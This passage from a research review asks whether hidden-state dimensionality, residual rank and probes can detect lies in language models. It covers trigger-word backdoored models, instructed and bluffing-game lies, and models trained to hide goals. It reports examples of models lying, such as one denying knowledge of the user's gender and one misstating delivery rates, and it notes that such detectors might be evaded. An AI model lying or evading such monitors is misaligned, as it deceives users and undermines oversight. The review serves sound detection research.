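- **Wording of the prompt.** Adding "Is the following correct?" and a cue for the answer made the direction for simple facts almost perpendicular to the original one.

The signal can also be a very small part of the representation. In one late layer, the truth direction carried 17% of the variance for simple statements about cities but only 1% for sums with one operation, although true and false sums were still separable. A signal that small would barely affect a measure of total dimensionality. For sums with two or three operations, true and false statements were increasingly mixed. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model itself could judge these statements,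 so the failure to separate them may come from the model's arithmetic or from the linear readout.

One reason for poor transfer could be that readouts rely on two kinds of evidence. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes on twelve models' answers, then blocked the flow of information from the key words of the question to everything after them. They call the probe predictions that changed "question-anchored" and those that stayed the same "answer-anchored".

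Sorting answers by whether the verdict changed guarantees some difference between the groups, so the follow-up tests are more informative. When Luo, Peng and colleagues removed the question entirely, the verdicts on answer-anchored cases stayed much the same. When they swapped in key words from another question, which should make a correct answer wrong, the verdict changed far more often in question-anchored cases. Question-anchored answers were also more often correct and tended to concern better-known people and things. For obscure facts, the probe seemed to rely on the answer alone.

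Training a separate probe for each group improved detection. On TriviaQA, the AUROC for one Llama 3 model rose from 0.776 to 0.812, and strengthening or weakening the flow from question to answer raised it to 0.831. A probe trained mostly on well-known facts could therefore fail on obscure ones because the useful evidence is elsewhere in the hidden state.

Even a readout that works may duplicate information already available in the model's output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first built a strong detector from output-side information. Adding hidden states raised its AUROC by about 0.004 for open-ended answers and 0.039 for multiple-choice ones.

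### Comparison with the monkeys' errors

In the experiment on monkeys remembering two objects, dimensionality fell before an error. Yin and colleagues found higher dimensionality around false answers. These results concern different quantities, so they do not necessarily conflict.

| | Monkeys | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Set of patterns | Responses to 12 task conditions | One answer and its 500 nearest neighbours |
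| Measure | Number of groupings a linear readout can make | How similar the distances to the neighbours are |
| Variation that counts | Differences that recur on held-out trials | Any difference between neighbours |
| Change with errors | Fell | Rose |

Dimensionality across conditions could fall while local dimension rises in the same population. Suppose that on correct trials the average responses to the four coloured shapes span three dimensions, and individual trials scatter around each average along a single line. On error trials, neuron C stops firing, so the averages span only two dimensions, but individual trials scatter around each average in five directions. Dimensionality across conditions has fallen from three to two. If each trial's nearest neighbours are other trials with the same coloured shape, local dimension has risen from one to five. The reverse could also happen, so a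 change in one measure doesn't predict the change in the other.

The errors may also have different causes, so there is no reason to expect the same geometric change in all of them. The monkeys still had the individual objects in memory, but the responses to combinations had weakened. In mice, the loss of XOR information before errors does not seem to come from disengagement, since Kira and colleagues found that error trials were mixed in with correct ones and took about as long. A language model may give a false answer because it never learned the fact, or learned a popular misconception and repeats it confidently.

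A proper comparison would apply both measures to both systems. Researchers could ask a model about 12 fixed combinations, such as the capital, currency and official language of four countries, in enough wordings that it sometimes gets each one wrong. They could then count the groupings of these combinations that a linear readout can separate, first for correct answers and then for an equal number of false ones. In monkeys, they could estimate the local dimension around single trials, using the same number of neighbours for correct and error trials. If false answers lowered the first measure in the model and errors raised the second in the monkeys, the apparent conflict would come from the choice of measure.

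## Whether dimensionality shows that a model is lying

A language model lies when it states something that its internal states represent as false. This definition does not require an intention to mislead, and it excludes honest mistakes. It also allows a lie to be true by accident. Suppose a model had wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a user told it to answer incorrectly. If it then said "Canberra", it would be lying.

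Researchers usually have to infer what a model treats as false from its behavior. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) takes a model's belief to be whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pressures it to lie. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) accepts any of three kinds of evidence of belief: the conversation clearly states the fact, the model changes its answer once the pressure is gone, or its training could only have succeeded if it had learned the fact.

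Evidence from models prompted to lie can mislead, because the prompt may instead change what the model believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini was very hard to convince otherwise, so they think the prompt had changed its belief about its identity. In more obviously fictional scenarios, telling Gemini to stop roleplaying almost always worked.

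### Why a lie might add dimensions

A lie might add dimensions through the kind of conflict that the D-Score is meant to detect. If a model represents Canberra as Australia's capital but outputs Sydney, its hidden states may carry both cities, as well as whatever causes the wrong output, while an honest answer needs only Canberra.

A lie does not necessarily add dimensions to a model's representations. A model might represent statements as true or false along a single axis, and a lie could move its hidden state from one end of that axis to the other. The model might also drop the correct answer in an early layer and carry only the false one through later layers. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether lies raise dimensionality.

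### Residual rank in models with a trigger word

The most direct test comes from Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, who put the hidden states of all the tokens in one text into a matrix and calculated its *residual rank*:

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (sum of all σ)

The σs are the matrix's singular values, from largest to smallest, and the result is averaged over the layers. A residual rank of 0.2 means that a fifth of the total lies outside the eight strongest directions. Although residual rank is a share rather than a count of dimensions, it rises when a text's hidden states spread over more directions.

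Nyoma first trained two sizes of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to answer simple questions wrongly when the prompt contained a trigger word and correctly otherwise. For comparison, Nyoma trained separate "naive liars" only on the wrong answers. If false answers alone raised residual rank, the naive liars would also have a high residual rank.

| Model and prompt | Answer | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
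|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a trigger, trigger absent | Correct | 0.076 | 0.082 |
| Trained with a trigger, trigger present | Wrong | 0.165 | 0.178 |
| Naive liar, no trigger | Wrong | 0.077 | 0.078 |

Residual rank was 2.1 to 2.3 times higher in the triggered models than in the naive liars, even though both gave the same wrong answers. Nyoma attributes the difference to a conflict between the triggered models' knowledge and their answers.

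The trigger word could also explain the difference. It appears only in the condition with the high residual rank, and the two conditions without it have almost the same value. Residual rank is very sensitive to length in short texts. If a text's hidden states were equal in magnitude and perpendicular to one another, ten tokens would give a residual rank of 0.2 and twelve would give 0.33. Real hidden states are less regular, but the example shows that a couple of extra tokens can raise the measure without any lie. A fairer comparison would put the same word in the naive liars' prompts and include a model that learns to answer correctly after the word.

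Either label may also be wrong. GPT-2 learned from a large collection of web pages before this training, so the naive liars may have retained some of the correct answers. The triggered models may not have been lying. Smith and colleagues argue that a model trained to answer wrongly after a cue could be producing a conditioned response, or could have learned that the cue changes which answer is right.

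### Instructed lies and a bluffing game

Nyoma then tested three models that had not been specifically trained to lie. Nyoma prompted each model to roleplay in a story where the correct answer was wrong, and to stay in character. Nyoma kept only the questions that a model answered correctly when asked plainly and incorrectly in the story, then compared the two answers to each.

| Model | Facts | Honest answers | Instructed lies | Ratio |
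|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 18 | 0.160 | 0.227 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 40 | 0.198 | 0.279 | 1.4 |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion | 34 | 0.117 | 0.300 | 2.6 |

The lie had a higher residual rank than the honest answer for every fact in all three models. In Phi-3, the lowest rank for a lie was above the highest rank for an honest answer.

The roleplay prompts were longer than the plain questions, so Nyoma ran a length control on the smallest Qwen model. Padding the honest prompts to the same length with repeated "Note:" tokens lowered the ratio of lying to honest dimensionality from 1.49 to 1.33, which removed about a quarter of the gap. Dimensionality was still higher for the lie on all 20 facts. However, hidden states for a repeated word tend to be similar, so this padding probably adds fewer directions than the varied words of a roleplay instruction. An honest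 roleplay prompt of the same length would be a better control.

Because the earlier prompts had told the models which answer was wrong, a further test used a bluffing game. The prompt told the model that it knew the answer but had to make the user believe something false to win. The larger Qwen model invented a lie for 24 of 35 facts and Phi-3 for 11. In a control of similar length, the models helped a teammate by telling the truth. Every lie had a higher residual rank than the true answer to the same question.

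When Nyoma also told the models to sound natural and avoid suspicion, the lies remained just as easy to separate from the truth. The lies' residual rank rose further, but the prompt was also longer, so Nyoma does not attribute the rise to concealment. A model trained to keep its residual rank low might still escape detection, but nobody has tested this.

The game is the strongest part of the study because it comes closest to matching the prompts. But the models were still instructed to deceive, so their hidden states could reflect the goal of the game rather than the lie. Lies without such an instruction were too rare to study. When Nyoma applied only social pressure, a Qwen model gave in on one of 27 facts.

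Uncertainty can raise residual rank too. In the smallest Qwen model, honest mistakes averaged 0.208 and correct answers to different questions averaged 0.176. In the larger Qwen model, mistakes averaged 0.227, between the averages for honest answers and lies. Nyoma avoids this problem by comparing two answers to the same question, but a user normally has only one. Even with two answers, a rule that labels the one with the higher residual rank a lie would be wrong whenever both were honest.

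### How deceptive instructions change hidden states

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, looked for the directions that change when a model follows an instruction to lie. They gave Llama (8 billion parameters) and Gemma (9 billion) statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." The models had to reply "True" or "False" under a neutral instruction, an instruction to be truthful or an instruction to be deceptive.

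Linear probes could predict the instructed reply under all three instructions, most accurately around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. The reply under a deceptive instruction is the opposite of the correct one, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other with its sign reversed. The hidden states therefore still separated true statements from false ones. This is compatible with a lie that reverses a signal without adding dimensions. However, the probes cannot show whether the direction they use represents the truth of the statement or the word the model is about to produce.

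To examine this change, Long and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that re-express a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The average features under the truthful and neutral instructions were very similar, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 (1 means that two lists point in the same direction). The deceptive instruction produced a much larger shift, concentrated in Llama between layers 10 and 16. A few features were strongly active under one kind of instruction and nearly inactive under the other. Long and colleagues call these a compact "honesty subspace", but they did not measure whether deception changed the total number of dimensions.

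These features may respond to the instruction to deceive rather than to the lie itself. Llama's accuracy on simple statements fell from 97% to 10% when it was told to deceive, so it usually complied. On statements joined by "or", its accuracy was close to 50% under every instruction, so many of its replies to the deceptive prompt were correct. Comparing the features for correct and incorrect replies to the deceptive prompt would help separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of lying. Long and colleagues also did not test whether changing the features changes the replies.

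### Whether deceptive answers occupy narrower regions

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) reach a conclusion in *Think Before You Lie* that seems to conflict with Nyoma's. They gave models moral dilemmas in which being honest meant giving something up. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and the user would lose a pay rise by correcting the manager. The model had to recommend either the honest or the deceptive option.

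Yuan and colleagues then tested how easily each recommendation changed by paraphrasing the dilemma, having the model reason through it again, and adding random noise to its activations. In all three tests, deceptive recommendations changed to honest ones more often than the reverse. They infer that deception occupies narrower regions of the activity space, so a small disturbance is more likely to push the model out of them.

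The difference in flip rates is not evidence about lies in the sense used here, since a model can sincerely recommend that someone else deceive a manager. Part of the difference may also have a simpler explanation. If a model recommended honesty 80% of the time on every dilemma, and each attempt were independent, then 80% of its deceptive recommendations would flip on a second attempt but only 20% of its honest ones, whatever the shape of the regions. The models favoured honesty in about 80% of cases when they had to answer immediately.

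Yuan and colleagues ran a more direct test on the hidden states from just before the final choice. They took pairs of states that had led to the same kind of recommendation, moved step by step from one to the other, and checked whether the model would still make that choice. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters did so along all 192 paths between honest states, but along only 161 of the 192 between deceptive ones. The researchers suggest that the deceptive states may form separate islands. In Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters, the choice stayed the same along every path of both kinds until they added noise.

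Deceptive states can occupy narrower regions than honest states and still have higher dimensionality, because width and the number of directions are different properties. Shrinking variances of 8, 1 and 1 to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 leaves the participation ratio unchanged. Suppose that honest states fill one large flat disc, while deceptive states form four small clusters at the corners of a triangular pyramid. The deceptive states span three dimensions and the honest states span two, even though noise can easily push a state out of a small cluster and a path between clusters crosses a gap.

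The Gemma results partly fit this picture. The average cosine similarity was 0.88 between deceptive states and 0.94 between honest ones. If the states are scaled to length 1, their total variance is 1 minus the average similarity, so the deceptive states were about twice as spread out (0.12 against 0.06). Total variance does not measure how many directions the spread covers.

The two studies also measured different sets of patterns, and dimensionality depends on the set. Nyoma used all the tokens of one text, while Yuan and colleagues compared single states from many dilemmas. Calculating both residual rank and resistance to noise for the same lies would show whether the two are correlated.

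### When lies are rare

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the answers it flags if lies are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are lies, and a detector catches 95% of lies but flags 5% of honest answers. It flags 95 lies and 495 honest answers, so only about 16% of the flagged answers are lies.

The table repeats this calculation with published results for other detectors that read hidden states, keeping the share of lies at 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, corrected an error in how an earlier study set its threshold, which lowered the share of lies its probe caught from at least 96% to 73%. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained a probe on one dataset and used it on another.

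| Detector | Lies caught | Honest answers flagged | Flagged answers that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| Same detector with fewer false alarms | 95% | 1% | 49% |
| Probe corrected by Cooney and colleagues | 73% | 1% | 43% |
| Highest result on any model in Al Zami and colleagues | 47% | 1% | 32% |
| Probe used on a new dataset by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues | 99% | about 50% | 2% |

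Small experiments cannot show that false alarms are rare enough. Nyoma could separate Phi-3's lies perfectly from 34 honest answers, but a detector that flags 8% of honest answers in the long run still has about a 5% chance of flagging none of 34. If 1% of all answers were lies and that detector caught every one, only about 11% of the answers it flagged would be lies. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1% takes about 300 honest answers without a false alarm.

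### What a convincing test would need

A convincing test would include lies that the model was not instructed to tell. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues found that their probes detected instructed lies almost perfectly but performed at or near chance on spontaneous ones. Some of the spontaneous lies were hard to classify. In one, a model told a coordinator that it was meeting 82% of its commitments to refugee shelters, then admitted that the last delivery had been 40% short. If a detector misses such a reply, the detector may be failing, or the reply may be only partly a lie.

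Researchers can train models to lie instead of instructing them to, but they then have to show that the models believe something other than what they say. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide a behaviour or belief, and selected training examples in which the models' written reasoning revealed it. One model denied knowing that the user was a woman, yet used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French. Two probes and a classifier based on the models' yes-or-no answers had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models' lies (guessing scores 0.5). A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to select the examples.

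The lies and honest answers should also match in wording, length and difficulty. Al Zami and colleagues compared cases in which a model gave the same reply, "I do not know the answer." The reply was a lie if the model had shown that it knew the answer, and honest otherwise. On this test in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, directions that had seemed to detect lies had an AUROC of about 0.72, no better than the best random directions. A direction based on whether the model knew the answer reached 0.79. The questions still differed, so topic or difficulty could explain part of that result.

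Residual rank could be tested in the same way, calculated over the reply alone so that neither wording nor length could explain a difference. The formula would need a cut-off below eight, because a reply of about seven tokens has at most seven singular values and its residual rank would otherwise always be zero. The test would also have to judge each reply separately, using a threshold set in advance from other honest answers. It would need to include several kinds of lie, since *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared fabrication, omission and exaggeration and found that none was consistently the easiest to detect.

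Finally, dimensionality would have to detect lies that simpler methods miss. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, then tested them on eight models trained to deny a hidden goal. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the models, but only 0.63 for the worst. A much simpler method did about as well. It compared the probabilities a model gave to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether it had been truthful, and its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. One of the team's probe designs uses the covariance of the hidden states across tokens, as the participation ratio does, but it learns from training which directions matter.

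Nyoma's data cannot show whether residual rank adds anything to a probe. In the smallest Qwen model, a linear probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, although all the lies used the same roleplay template. Residual rank has the advantage of needing no labelled lies. Researchers could test its value by combining it with a trained probe and checking whether the pair catches more unprompted lies than the probe alone at the same false-alarm rate.
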